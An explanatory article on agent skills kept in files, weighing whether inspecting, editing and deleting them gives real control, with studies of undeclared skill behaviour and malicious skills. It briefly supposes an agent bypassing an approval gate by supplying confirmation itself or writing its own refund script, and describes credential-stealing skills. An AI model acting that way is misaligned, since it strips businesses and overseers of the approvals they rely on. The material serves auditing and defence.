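# Keeping agent skills in files instead of weights: inspection, editing and removal as safety measures

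## What is an externalized skill?

An externalized skill, or written skill, is know-how for a class of tasks that an AI agent keeps in files and loads when a task calls for it. The files contain instructions, and often scripts and reference documents. The main alternative is to store the know-how in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that nobody can read as text. Developers adopted written skills mostly for convenience, since a company can teach an agent its own way of working without training a model. The files may also matter for AI safety because people can inspect, edit and delete them, although this doesn't necessarily let people do the same to the agent's abilities.

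An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The model takes in text and produces text, so it needs the harness to change a database or send an email. The harness also gives the model its context (the text in front of it at a given step), its tools, its memory and its permissions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a practical agent as "a model operating inside a harness". The same model can therefore make quite different agents in different harnesses. For example, a model can explain a refund in detail but can't issue one unless its harness connects it to a payments system.

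### Where know-how can sit

A model's weights already hold many procedures. After training on large bodies of text, a model can debug a program or summarize a contract with no special preparation. This generality is the strength of weights, but changing or checking one thing in them is difficult. Zhou and colleagues point out that correcting a single fact takes retraining or a targeted edit, either of which can disturb other abilities, and that auditing is hard because the relevant knowledge is scattered across billions of parameters.

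An agent's know-how can exist outside its weights as written instructions, code, or memory records. A memory record describes what happened in one case, whereas an instruction describes how to handle such cases in general. The two overlap, since twenty detailed records of past refunds contain most of what a refund procedure would.

The word "skill" has been no help in keeping these apart. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, went through 124 papers and found at least six structurally different things under that name, from Python functions to adapters (small sets of extra weights trained for a task) to bare labels for what an agent supposedly does. Li also graded representative systems on whether a person can audit the skill as text, revise it without retraining, and carry it over to another model. Condensed to the places that matter here, the grades come out roughly like this:

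| Where the know-how sits | Auditable as text | Revisable without retraining | Usable with another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, including adapters | No | No | No |
| Written instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code | Yes | Yes | Partly: the other model needs the same software environment |
| Memory records | Yes | Partly | Yes |

"Externalized skill" covers the instructions and the code. It excludes adapters, which are weights stored separately, and raw memory records that a person or program hasn't yet turned into a reusable procedure.

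Skills also differ from tools. For Zhou and colleagues, a tool exposes an operation, such as searching a database, and a skill lays out how to carry out a kind of task with the available operations. Li instead calls the same Python function a tool if it comes ready-made from outside and a skill if the agent writes, revises and maintains it. Zhou and colleagues' distinction is more useful for questions of control, because an operator can withdraw a tool and leave the skill in place, or do the reverse.

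### From Voyager to SKILL.md

An influential early example is Voyager, an agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built to play the video game Minecraft. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 only through queries, so the model's weights never changed, and everything the agent learned went into a library of programs. GPT-4 proposed a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and wrote code for it. The code ran in the game, and errors went back to GPT-4 for another try, up to four rounds. A second GPT-4 instance judged whether the task had succeeded. If it had, the system added the program to the library, indexed by a numerical representation of its description. For each later task, the system retrieved the five programs whose descriptions matched best.

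To see what the library was worth, Wang and colleagues dropped the agent into a new world with an empty inventory and set it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. With the library it completed all twelve attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, depending on the task. Without the library it still completed eleven, in 26 to 36 rounds. So the files mostly bought speed, and GPT-4 with the rest of Voyager's machinery could manage nearly everything unaided. A different agent, AutoGPT, failed all twelve attempts by itself and completed four once it had Voyager's library, which suggests that the know-how really did travel with the files. (Three attempts per task is a tiny sample, and Minecraft is a game about which the internet has written a lot.)

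Voyager's skills were programs, but the format that later spread consists mostly of prose. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in October 2025 after finding that its coding agent, Claude Code, handled general knowledge work well but often lacked the procedures needed for particular business tasks. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. In December 2025 the company published the format as an open standard. By April 2026, GitHub offered a command that installs the same skill in its own Copilot, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and several other agents (GitHub, 2026).

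In October 2026 Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports more than 70 compatible platforms, 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. The foundation's own announcement, Jones's *Agent Skills*, says the last two figures come from a single registry over seven months. They measure copying more than use. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate crawl that found 138,133 public skill files after exact duplicates were removed, 17,284 of them from one repository.

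### Inside a skill folder

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md, the skill file. The file opens with a short block of metadata. The only required fields are a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The body follows, in ordinary formatted text with no restrictions on form. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to read, and assets such as templates. The official checking program tests the metadata and naming rules but not the quality of the instructions.

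An invented example will make this concrete. An online shop uses an agent to answer its customers, and somebody at the shop writes a skill for refunds. (Real ones look similar: Microsoft's *Agent Skills*, a documentation page, has a sample for expense reports with a policy document and a validation script.) The shop's folder contains a refund policy, a script that sends the payment, and this skill file:

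```
---
name: customer-refunds
description: Checks and issues refunds for online orders. Use when
  a customer asks for money back or disputes a charge.
---
1. Find the order and confirm that this customer placed it.
2. Compare the reason with references/refund-policy.md.
3. Work out the amount, less any earlier refund on the order.
4. Up to $200, go ahead.
5. Above $200, send the case to the internal address
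   refund-approvals and wait. Issue nothing until a manager
   has approved it.
6. Run scripts/issue_refund.py with the order number and amount.
7. Tell the customer the amount and when to expect it.
```

These lines mix several kinds of content. Finding the order, checking the reason, subtracting earlier refunds and writing to the customer make up a general procedure that any strong model can already follow. The $200 limit and the internal address are local facts, which even a highly capable model can't reliably supply without seeing the shop's files. Jones refers to this kind of content when she writes that an agent may know how to perform a task without knowing a team's process or what the team counts as a good result.

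Requiring a manager's approval is an execution condition, a rule about when an action is permitted. Zhou and colleagues call such rules normative constraints and count them as one component of a skill, along with the steps and the rules of thumb for choosing between steps. The script differs from the instructions because, once it runs, it does the same thing every time with the same input, while the instructions take effect only through the model's reading of them.

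Most published skills are about this simple, though longer. The median body in the crawl by Zhang and colleagues has 169 lines and 687 words.

### How the agent comes to use it

An agent with two hundred skills cannot keep the full text of all of them in its context, because space is limited and irrelevant text can make it perform worse. The standard handles this through progressive disclosure, which gives the agent a little information about every skill and the full text of only those it picks.

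When a session starts, the harness copies the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt, the text the model receives before any user request. Agent Skills puts this at about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). At this point the shop's agent has a sentence or two about refunds in its context, but not the $200 limit or the rule about managers.

A customer then writes that a blender arrived broken and asks for a refund. The model has to judge from the descriptions whether any skill applies, so a badly written description can leave a good skill unused. Zhang and colleagues found that 52.3% of public skills lacked guidance on when to use them. They also tested search on a sample of 20,000 skills, using queries derived from the skills' metadata. The right skill came first 88.5% of the time if its description was sound and 82.6% if it was defective.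 The gap is fairly modest, and the test used keyword matching, whereas real agents let the model choose from the whole list.

If the model picks the refund skill, it loads the body. In Anthropic's design, the agent opens SKILL.md with an ordinary file-reading command, while in Microsoft's it calls a dedicated tool, `load_skill`. Either way, the whole body enters the context alongside the customer's message and everything else the model is working from. Loading only adds this text, and nothing in the file makes the model carry out the seven steps.

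The agent uses the rest of the skill as needed. Step 2 points to the refund policy, which the agent may or may not open. Step 6 calls for the script. According to Anthropic's documentation, when an agent runs a script, only the output enters the context, not the code. The agent can therefore send a payment through a program it has not read. Whether it can run the program depends on the harness. For example, the Python version of Microsoft's framework stops with an error if a skill folder contains scripts and the developer has not supplied a component to run them.

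### Capability, permission and habit

"The agent can issue refunds" might mean that it knows how to, that the shop allows it to, or that it routinely does. These don't always go together, but discussions of removing a skill tend not to distinguish them.

Capability is what an agent can do when it tries. Its ability to handle refunds comes from the general procedure in the weights and from the local facts and the script in the folder. Permission is what the harness and the systems behind it allow: which tools the agent can call, which credentials it holds, and which actions must wait for a human. *Build once, run on any agent* (Griffiths, 2026), a guide for GitHub's users, also separates the two. It puts skills in files that teams can review and reuse, while tools and permissions stay specific to the host, the product that runs the agent. Habit is what the agent usually does. An agent with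 the ability and access to refund $500 on its own may still write to a manager every time because the skill file includes that step.

Step 5 of the refund skill is a sentence in the model's context, not a permission, and it works only to the extent that the model follows it. To make it a permission, the shop would have to build the check into the payments system, so that a refund above $200 fails without a manager's sign-off. Zhou and colleagues place such permission checks and approval gates in the harness, not the skill. However, the Agent Skills standard also has an optional metadata field, `allowed-tools`, which lists tools that the skill may use without further approval. The standard marks the field as experimental, and support for it varies, but where a harness implements it, the skill folder contains some permissions as well as know-how.

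Suppose the shop decides that its agent should stop handling refunds. Deleting the folder removes the limit, the address, the approval rule and the script. The general procedure remains in the weights, so if the agent still has a working connection to the payments system, a capable model may work out how to issue refunds anyway. Revoking the payment credential blocks refunds regardless of what is in the weights, but if the folder is still in place, the agent will probably keep opening refund cases and promising customers refunds it can't issue.

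An agent may also keep following an old procedure after someone has updated the skill file. Zhou and colleagues warn that this can happen because the earlier version remains in the session's context or in a cached summary, though they add that direct evidence is still limited. The shop could remove the general procedure only by changing the weights, which a business that rents its model from another company usually can't do.

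## Why might keeping skills in files make an agent safer?

The refund skill gives the shop a kind of control that it would lose if a developer trained the same rules into the model. A manager can open the file to check the $200 limit, lower the limit to $100, or delete the whole folder, and each takes about a minute. Advocates of written skills think the same could hold for capabilities with much more at stake than refunds. At its strongest, their argument has five premises:

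1. People can read a skill file, while nobody can yet read weights in comparable detail.
2. People can change a skill in one place and keep a history of its versions.
3. People can delete a skill at once, cheaply and without damage to the agent's other abilities.
4. The agent's behaviour depends on the file.
5. Nothing else, such as the weights, the agent's memory or another copy, also holds what the file holds.

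People can read an agent's skill files to find out what it can do, edit them to change its abilities, and delete them to remove those abilities.

The first three premises are fairly easy to accept, though a person can read every line of a skill and still not foresee what its scripts and the model will do together. But they are only about files, so the conclusion about the agent also depends on premises 4 and 5. Suppose the manager lowers the limit to $100 and the agent keeps approving $180 refunds by itself. Then premise 4 is false, and the money still goes out even though the file is legible and the version history shows who changed what. If the model can still work out refunds after the shop deletes the folder, premise 5 is false, because deleting the skill didn't remove the ability.

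Either premise can fail without the other. An agent may follow the refund file line by line and still do nearly as well without it, much as GPT-4 completed eleven of twelve Minecraft attempts without Voyager's library. Conversely, the internal address for approvals may appear only in the file, and the agent may never write to that address.

Which premise matters more depends on what the shop wants to do. It needs premise 4 to predict what the agent will do from reading a file. To learn from the library what the agent can't do, it needs premise 5, because a missing skill is informative only if the know-how could not be anywhere else. Editing a skill requires both premises, since the agent has to follow the new text and no older version can remain elsewhere. Deleting a skill mostly requires premise 5.

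Sceptics deny both, but whether each is true depends on the written skill. Premise 5 is plausible for the $200 limit but very implausible for the general skill of looking up an order. This is a problem for the safety case, because much of the know-how that people would most like to remove from an agent, such as how to break into a computer network, is general.

### Who argues for it

Zhou and colleagues make the broadest case, arguing that writing a skill down turns expertise from something hidden in the model into "an explicit object that can be inspected, discussed, revised, and governed". They would leave stable, general competence in the weights and keep whatever changes often or needs approval and rollback outside them. They also argue that the more consequential an agent's actions are, the stronger the case for putting the logic behind them where people can inspect it.

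Part of Zhou and colleagues' argument is that safety training only makes behaviour more or less probable, whereas software can enforce external constraints every time. This is true of a block in a payments system, but not of a sentence in SKILL.md, which the model can fail to follow. They call their account of why skills help "primarily theoretical rather than directly empirical", and they warn that a model may follow a skill's wording but miss its purpose.

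Practitioners argue that teams can manage skills with tools they already use. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, storing a skill as a folder of files lets teams track changes in Git (the usual version-control program), roll back mistakes, keep audit trails and require approval for changes. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) also notes that developers can update plain-text skills without expensive retraining. These points concern premise 2, which long experience with ordinary software supports.

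The O'Reilly article then makes the stronger claim that the skill file shows its reader "exactly why an agent behaves a certain way". This assumes premise 4. The article's evidence comes from a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which skills raised average performance by 13.2 percentage points but lowered it on 24 of 85 tasks. These results show that skill files change what agents achieve, but not that an agent did what its file said, let alone that the file explains a particular action.

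### A skill library with a replayable log

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026) make a more specific claim about auditing in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, TrackRL, trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and maintains a library of written skills during training. A second model writes each skill, which is only a few sentences long, after studying a failed attempt. They tested the system with a small model (4 billion parameters) on simulated household chores and on coding tasks in simulated apps.

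During training, the model makes eight attempts at the same task. For each skill that looks relevant, the system in effect tosses a coin before each attempt to decide whether the model will see it. (It also reserves some attempts without skills.) If *n*⁺ attempts had the skill and *c*⁺ of them succeeded, while *n*⁻ attempts lacked it and *c*⁻ succeeded, the comparison is

*d* = *c*⁺/*n*⁺ − *c*⁻/*n*⁻.

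If the model succeeds in three of four attempts with the skill and one of four without it, the difference is 0.5. The task and the model are the same in both cases, and the system separately decides at random whether to provide each skill, so the difference doesn't reflect an easy task or the help of another skill. The system averages many such comparisons to get the skill's utility, giving more weight to recent ones and to those with similar numbers of attempts with and without the skill. For skills that cover a whole task, it also estimates "mastery", which is roughly how often the model succeeds without the skill.

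These two numbers come close to measuring premises 4 and 5. Utility indicates whether success depends on the skill's text, and mastery indicates whether the model can succeed without it. Once a skill has at least ten comparisons, the system removes it as harmful if its utility is clearly below zero. It retires a whole-task skill if its utility is zero or less and its mastery is clearly high. The system retired one skill at training step 39, after its mastery rose from 0.5 to 0.97 while its utility stayed at zero.

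TrackRL records each decision with the statistics behind it, so that a third party "can replay offline why a skill was kept, retired, or removed". Zhu and colleagues say this in a note on broader impacts but don't test it. They tested performance instead. When training started from the untrained base model, TrackRL's best version completed 78.1% of household tasks in familiar room layouts using its skill library, compared with 58.6% for the same kind of training without skills.

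The replay claim is still plausible, since the decisions are simple arithmetic on recorded outcomes. But an auditor would have to read the log's terms carefully. "Harmful" means that a skill lowered the success rate, so a skill that made the agent better at something dangerous would count as useful and stay. "Retired" means that the model now does well without the text, so removing the file leaves the ability in place, while someone deleting a skill for safety wants the ability gone. *Beyond Gain* (2026), an audit of published retirement rules, found that they can also discard skills the model has not internalized. Zhu and colleagues caution that a harmful skill stays in the library until enough comparisons accumulate, and that real deployments would need checks that work sooner.

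### What governance would add

Ordinary version control records who edited a file and when, but, as Li points out, not what evidence justified admitting it to the library. If the refund skill starts to fail, the shop will want to know which tests it once passed and whether it would pass them now. Li lists eight controls that a defensible deployment would need. Applied to the refund skill, they look like this:

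| Control | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Admission scanner | Check the text, the script and their origin before the shop installs the folder |
| Registry monitor | Catch descriptions written to get a skill chosen when it shouldn't be |
| Package manifest | List the software, permissions, network addresses and tools the skill needs |
| Invocation audit | Judge whether this customer's request is a proper occasion for the skill |
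| Runtime containment | Limit the files, connections and output channels the script can reach |
| Provenance log | Record every addition, revision, merger, split and deletion |
| Release gate | Hold the skill back until it meets company policy and the rules for payments |
| Market governance | Settle ownership, repairs and takedown if the shop publishes the skill |

Li found many studies of attacks and partial defences, but few systems that combine the defences. Existing manifests give little information. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 research skills, all with version numbers, but only 100 list the tools they use in the `allowed-tools` field. Of those, 94 list a shell, which lets an agent run almost any command. The O'Reilly article presents the field as a way to restrict a skill to the tools listed, but *Scientific Agent Skills* calls it advisory, which is the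 safer assumption for an auditor.

Publication is even less controlled. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the major community marketplaces require no security review, and a single approval at installation gives a skill's instructions lasting authority. Takedown does work when someone finds the problem. Li cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, and 93.6% of the malicious skills were gone after the researchers reported them. But removing a skill from a registry doesn't by itself delete copies people have already installed.

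A version history also helps only if someone looks at it. *SkillWiki* (2026) presents a system that tracks where each skill came from and how it has changed, with a review process modelled on Git. By default, software agents propose, review and release the changes, and people can choose to step in.

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, starts from the rule that a skill is untrusted code until someone has verified it. Each skill would carry a signed manifest with a version number, the capabilities it may use, a sensitivity label and one of four verification levels. The signature shows who endorsed the skill, not that it behaves as described. Version numbers may only go up, so an attacker can't slip an old signed copy back in. The levels determine how often a person has to approve an irreversible action, such as sending a refund:

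- An *unverified* skill needs approval every time.
- A *declared* skill has a trusted signer who has examined it and vouches that it stays within its listed capabilities. The software then approves those actions automatically.
- A *tested* skill has also passed trials with agents that have instructions to do damage.
- A *formal* skill would come with a machine-checked proof that it stays within its list.

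Metere called the last level aspirational in May 2026, though *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey from June, already cites work on such proofs. The scheme is meant to reserve human attention for the skills that need it, because people who must approve everything soon approve without looking.

The tested part is a check on the log. After a run, software compares the changes that occurred with the actions that the log lists as approved and carried out, and the two must match one for one. Metere ran 27,000 simulations, a fifth of them clean and the rest with a planted fault, such as a change outside the log or an invented log entry. The check caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. But the faults were of kinds that the matching rule catches by definition, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The rule compares the type of action and its target but not the content, so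 a $500 refund in place of an approved $50 one would pass if it went to the right customer. Because the check covers only actions, it would work equally well for an agent whose skills were entirely in its weights, so the protection comes mostly from the harness rather than from keeping skills in files.

GovernSpec, a format for writing down the rules of a task, changes the skill's text instead. *Contractual Skills* (Liu, 2026) arranges SKILL.md under up to fourteen headings, including inputs, permissions, evidence and "human gates", which are points where a person must confirm. The shop's rule about managers would move from step 5 to a place where reviewers know to look. In an offline test on 48 invented tasks, Liu compared eight public skills with versions rewritten in this format, and the rate of critical errors fell from 8.3% to 1.3%. The judges were two AI models that had also written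 some of the answers. Another experiment compared the contractual version with a plain skill that had similar information but no such headings. The contractual version scored slightly higher on six models and slightly lower on two, so most of the benefit may come from writing the rules down rather than from the headings. Liu, who created GovernSpec, presents the headings as an aid to governance and says that software must still enforce the rules.

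### Is Markdown too loose?

Some developers think prose instructions shouldn't be used for anything that needs a guarantee. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which is about robots, says that "A tool is a contract" and "A skill is advice". The harness can check a tool call against a schema, test its safety and refuse permission. A skill is text that the model reads and may weigh, so nothing guarantees that the model will follow it. A robot can't undo a broken vase, so this design puts every physical action in a tool and uses skills only for conventions, such as how to tidy a desk.

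Peilivanidis (2026), in *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them*, agrees with the advocates that weights are a problem, at least for rented models, because customers can't compare two versions or roll back a change that made the model worse. Peilivanidis also criticizes "markdown files baptized as 'skills'" and proposes replacing them with Skillware, which bundles Python code with a typed contract (a list of the inputs the code accepts and the form each must take), short instructions and automated tests. In the refund example, the code could reject any refund above $200 that lacked confirmation, even if a customer had persuaded the model to issue it. Premise 4 would then hold for whatever the code covers.

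The guarantee has gaps, though. Skillware's code runs only if the model supplies the input `confirmed: true`, but a model persuaded to act could supply it without anyone's agreement unless the host program checks that a person agreed. The contract also governs only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with a shell and a payment credential could write its own refund script, even if the official script forbids the refund. Skillware prohibits improvised code for sensitive systems, but that rule holds only if the harness prevents the agent from writing and running such code.

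Peilivanidis tested 23 models under 368 conditions and found that small models with Skillware beat much larger models without it on complex workflows, with no errors in the inputs. This is good evidence about reliability and cost, but it doesn't show what happens when a model tries to bypass the gate.

Typed contracts also lose some of what made written skills popular. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, skills moved to prose because complex procedures and a company's context were hard to fit into typed interfaces, and because those interfaces required technical work from skill authors. The shop could easily put its $200 limit into code, but deciding whether a scratched blender counts as damaged takes judgement, so the shop still has to write a paragraph about it and rely on the model to follow it.

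## Does a skill file disclose what the skill does?

If the shop had downloaded its refund skill from a public registry instead of writing it, the manager would probably read the description before installing it, perhaps skim the rest of SKILL.md, and trust the script without reading it. The agent also picks skills by their descriptions and may run a script without reading it. A readable skill file therefore helps only if the parts people read accurately describe what the skill does.

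A skill's declared behaviour is what it claims to do, and its implemented behaviour is what its code and instructions would have an agent do. An auditor can compare the two before any agent runs the skill. In the refund skill, the description is clearly declaration and the payment script implementation. The seven steps are harder to classify because they are orders to the agent, but a manager who opens the file can also read them to learn what will happen. Researchers classify such text differently, and their choice greatly affects how much undisclosed behaviour they find.

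### A harmless flow that the description omits

The refund script has to prove to the payment company that it acts for the shop. Suppose it does this by reading the shop's secret key from the computer's settings and sending it with the order number and the amount. The skill's description covers only checking and issuing refunds, so it doesn't disclose that the script reads the key or sends it off the computer.

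Nothing is wrong here, as scripts that use an online service commonly work this way. But a script that steals the key may differ only in the address it sends the key to, so a check for undeclared flows will flag both.

### Comparing two sets of capabilities

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, treat the comparison as a subtraction of sets. They use a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading a project file, making a web request, running a program or sending a credential. For a skill *s*, *D*(*s*) is the set of capabilities that the metadata and description declare, and *A*(*s*) is the set that the code and instructions contain. The mismatches are then

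*U*(*s*) = *A*(*s*) \ *D*(*s*) and *O*(*s*) = *D*(*s*) \ *A*(*s*),

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". *U* holds what the skill does without declaring it, and *O* holds what it declares without doing it.

On a charitable reading, the refund skill's description declares one capability, making web requests, since a refund implies contacting a payment service. The script and instructions also involve reading a project file (the refund policy), reading a credential and sending a credential. So *U* contains these three capabilities and *O* is empty.

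Identifying the capabilities in each set is harder than subtracting one set from the other. Ordinary software parses the structured metadata and traces how data moves through the code. The tracing is thorough for Python but cruder for JavaScript and shell scripts, where it misses data that passes from one file to another. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the prose. It has to quote a passage from the skill for every capability it reports, and the software discards any claim whose quotation it can't find.

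Wu and colleagues ran this on 49,943 skills from the public registry of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and found 250,706 mismatches. They report that 80.0% of the skills had at least one mismatch that their software could group with similar ones, and 91.0% had at least one when ungrouped mismatches are also counted. A little over half of all the mismatches were undeclared capabilities. The rest were declarations that the skill never used, which fits authors copying a template and leaving its permissions in.

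It is unclear how far to trust these numbers. Two people checked 150 of the mismatches and both reached a definite answer on 122, of which at least 87.7% held up. Two AI models from outside the system checked a different sample and upheld only 61.1% of its claims about capabilities. The 80% is a classifier's estimate, and nobody has confirmed it skill by skill.

### Matching promises to steps

A list of capabilities is also too coarse to reveal many cases where a skill doesn't do what its documentation says. Suppose the documentation says that the export command produces a JSON file by default, but the script produces a CSV file. The skill writes a file either way, so its documented capabilities match its actual ones.

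This example comes from *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which compares behaviours instead of capabilities. A language model first sorts each passage by role, because a sentence in SKILL.md can be a declaration of what the skill does, an instruction to the agent, or both. Each behaviour gets a record of when it happens, what it affects, what results and where it appears in the files. Software then links related records into two graphs, one of declarations and one of implementation.

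The system searches these graphs in both directions. It first looks for an implementation step that matches each promise, then adds connected steps until together they cover the whole promise, since one line of description may take five steps of code. It then looks for a declaration that covers each implemented behaviour. Only the first search can find a promise that nothing implements, and only the second can find a behaviour that nothing declares. The system can report either problem, as well as a conflict between a promise and the code (as with JSON and CSV).

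The system must search everything relevant before it reports that a counterpart is missing. When Meng and colleagues switched off this requirement, false reports rose from 278 to 5,039.

The system was tested on 633 skills that people had reviewed by hand. Of these, 133 came from a security test set and 500 were the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, in June 2026. The reviewers found at least one inconsistency in 259 of the 500 popular skills, or 52%. Across all 633 skills they marked 442 inconsistencies. Unimplemented promises were the most common, with 218, followed by 183 conflicts and 41 undeclared behaviours.

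Researchers usually score detectors like this by F1, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. It equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct and recall *R* is the share of real cases that it catches. SkillConsist's F1 was 87.9% for deciding whether a skill had any inconsistency, but 62.5% for identifying the right inconsistency in the right place. On the first task, a language model that received all the files and looked for inconsistencies scored 68.8% on the popular skills, only slightly above the 68.2% that flagging all 500 skills without reading them would have scored.

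### Why estimates run from 9% to 80%

In *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much lower rate. They collected 4,556 skills that include code, from Anthropic, OpenAI and two community directories, and looked for security-relevant behaviour in the code that SKILL.md did not cover. Two people independently reviewed every skill. They found such behaviour in 428 skills (9.4%). In another 24.3%, the text was only less specific than the code. For example, it might mention a report but not that the script saves it to a particular folder.

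He and colleagues also built a detector, SkillScope, which caught 413 of the 428 and wrongly flagged 74 others, for a precision of 84.8% and a recall of 96.5%. The human labels used to calculate these figures may be incomplete, because each reviewer finished in about nine working days, or roughly a minute per skill, and some skills have long scripts.

| Study | What counts as a declaration | Skills | Share with a mismatch | Who decided |
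|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Metadata and description | 49,943 | 80.0% | Software and a language model |
| Meng and colleagues | Any passage that makes a claim | 500 most downloaded | 52% | Human reviewers |
| He and colleagues | All of SKILL.md | 4,556 with code | 9.4% | Human reviewers |

The difference in definitions alone could produce a large gap, but the table can't show how much of this gap it explains, because the samples also differ. For example, step 5 of the refund skill sends the customer's case to an internal address. Wu and colleagues would count this as undeclared because it appears in the instructions but not in the description, while He and colleagues would count it as disclosed because anyone who opens SKILL.md can see it. He and colleagues also leave out cases where the code doesn't do what was promised, which make up about half of what Meng and colleagues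 counted.

The practical lesson for the shop is to read the whole file, but even that isn't enough when the text misdescribes the code. *SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports 763 defects in 239 of 515 skills. One skill for making audiobooks joins the user's audio segments and then deletes the originals, which its instructions don't mention. Another offers a comprehensive security audit, but its script examines nothing and always reports success with an empty list of findings.

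The SkillSpec system infers from the surrounding text what each step of a skill should do, separately determines what the step does, and tests any discrepancy in an isolated environment. Human reviewers confirmed 67.1% of the defects it reported in code but only 55.4% of those in written instructions. Many of the false alarms about instructions arose because the system treated optional advice or examples as requirements. This weakness matters because 72.6% of the 7,577 skills with more than 1,000 installations each contained only text documents.

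### Careless or hostile?

Wu and colleagues also sorted 163,754 mismatches by apparent intent. They attributed 81.1% of these mismatches to oversight (including a few that they couldn't place) and 18.9% to hostile intent. Their system predicts that 8.8% of the skills in the registry are malicious.

The hostile shares are probably too high. Wu and colleagues checked a sample of the mismatches by hand, but not the labels for intent. One of their rules labels any undeclared combination of credentials and outgoing network traffic as credential theft, and their analysis doesn't record where the data goes, so the shop's refund script could count as theft. Such scripts are common. He and colleagues, who make no claim about intent, found that 212 of the 413 mismatches the detector caught involved code that read a credential and passed it to an outside service. *Scientific Agent Skills* describes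 the same false alarm in its own library, where scanners reported critical problems in 11 skills, 8 of which openly name a credential in their metadata. In the study that Li cites, confirmed malicious skills made up less than 0.2% of the total. It seems safe to conclude that most mismatches are careless, but how many are hostile remains uncertain.

Malicious skills exist, and scanners miss some of them. Wu and colleagues' detector reached an F1 of 94.9% on a test set of 906 skills, but most of the malicious ones were synthetic, and it caught 28 of the 44 real ones. Scanners also disagree. *Context Matters* (2026) compares five scanners on 27,111 skills, of which 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and 33 by all five.

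Careless mismatches between a skill's description and its behavior make auditing harder even when they are harmless. If half or more of all skills have inaccurate descriptions, an inaccuracy is weak evidence that the skill is harmful. Some mismatches also won't matter when the skill is used. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) points out that inspection can't show whether an agent will ever reach the inconsistent part, or how it will respond if it does.

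### Can a reader judge a skill by its text?

An auditor might also want to know whether a skill is any good. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, drew 26 practices from advice in 29 online sources on how to write skills. They call a violation a "skill smell", after "code smell", the programmers' term for a sign of possible trouble in code. Of 238 popular SKILL.md files, 237 had at least one smell, and the average file had 10.5. The smells rarely disappeared in later versions.

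Some of the smells are relevant to safety. About 77% of the files gave the agent no way to ask a human for feedback, and 67% had no guardrails against inappropriate or impossible tasks. The most common smell, found in 94% of the files, was having no text to discourage the agent from making excuses to skip steps.

These figures look worse than they are, partly because 20 of the 26 smells are omissions, so a short file for a simple job will have several. The refund skill has no examples, no progress tracking and nothing about excuses, and it may not need them. A language model detected most of the smells, with an F1 of 78% against human labels, and Hong and colleagues didn't measure whether smells make agents perform worse. At least one of the recommended practices, not prescribing an exact series of commands, lets the agent adapt but makes the skill harder for a reviewer to check.

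In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models write skills from records of an agent's earlier attempts at tasks, then gave each skill to that agent and measured how much its score changed. The tasks ranged from editing spreadsheets to fixing software. They then showed GPT-5.4 the texts of two skills written for the same agent and the same kind of task, and asked which would produce better performance. They used 151 pairs in which the two skills' effects differed by more than half a percentage point.

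GPT-5.4 picked the more useful of two skills 46.4% of the time, about the same as chance. When the skills' effects differed by at least 5 points, it was right only 15.8% of the time. That is far below chance, so the model was responding to something in the text that went with worse results. One pair of spreadsheet skills suggests what that might be. The better skill warned that the software might not evaluate formulas and told the agent to calculate the values itself, while the worse one gave general advice, such as to "resolve the contract before coding".

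Huang and colleagues identified three features that distinguished the more useful skills: explaining why agents fail, giving specific steps and forbidding particular risky actions. When GPT-5.4 used these criteria, its accuracy rose to 73.8%. The criteria came from pairs in the same experiments, so this figure probably overstates how well they would work elsewhere. However, when the researchers gave the criteria to the models that write skills, the new skills beat the originals in all nine combinations of agent and task that they tried, by 1.55 points on average.

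The test used a single judge model and no human readers, so it doesn't show that an expert would do as badly. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) reports that scores for the same skills vary with the model that grades them, so the choice of judge matters too. But any reader would still face part of the difficulty, because a skill's usefulness depends on the model using it as well as on the text. Huang and colleagues gave one spreadsheet skill to six models, and it raised their scores by 1.8 to 9.5 points.

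A reviewer can usually tell from a skill file what the skill is about and what it instructs the agent to do, but the file doesn't show how much better the agent will become at the task. For a dangerous task, the reviewer needs to know this most of all. Finding out requires testing the skill with the model that will use it.

### What an auditor could learn from weights

A skill file falls well short of telling its reader everything, but it should be compared with the same know-how stored in weights. A developer can publish a description of what a model should do, which would serve as *D*, but nobody can extract *A*, a list of what the weights enable the model to do, so the subtraction can't be done. Auditors mostly test the model's behaviour instead, which reveals only the behaviour that the tests happen to elicit. Researchers who study models' inner workings can identify some of the concepts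 and computations there, but can't yet list all of a model's skills.

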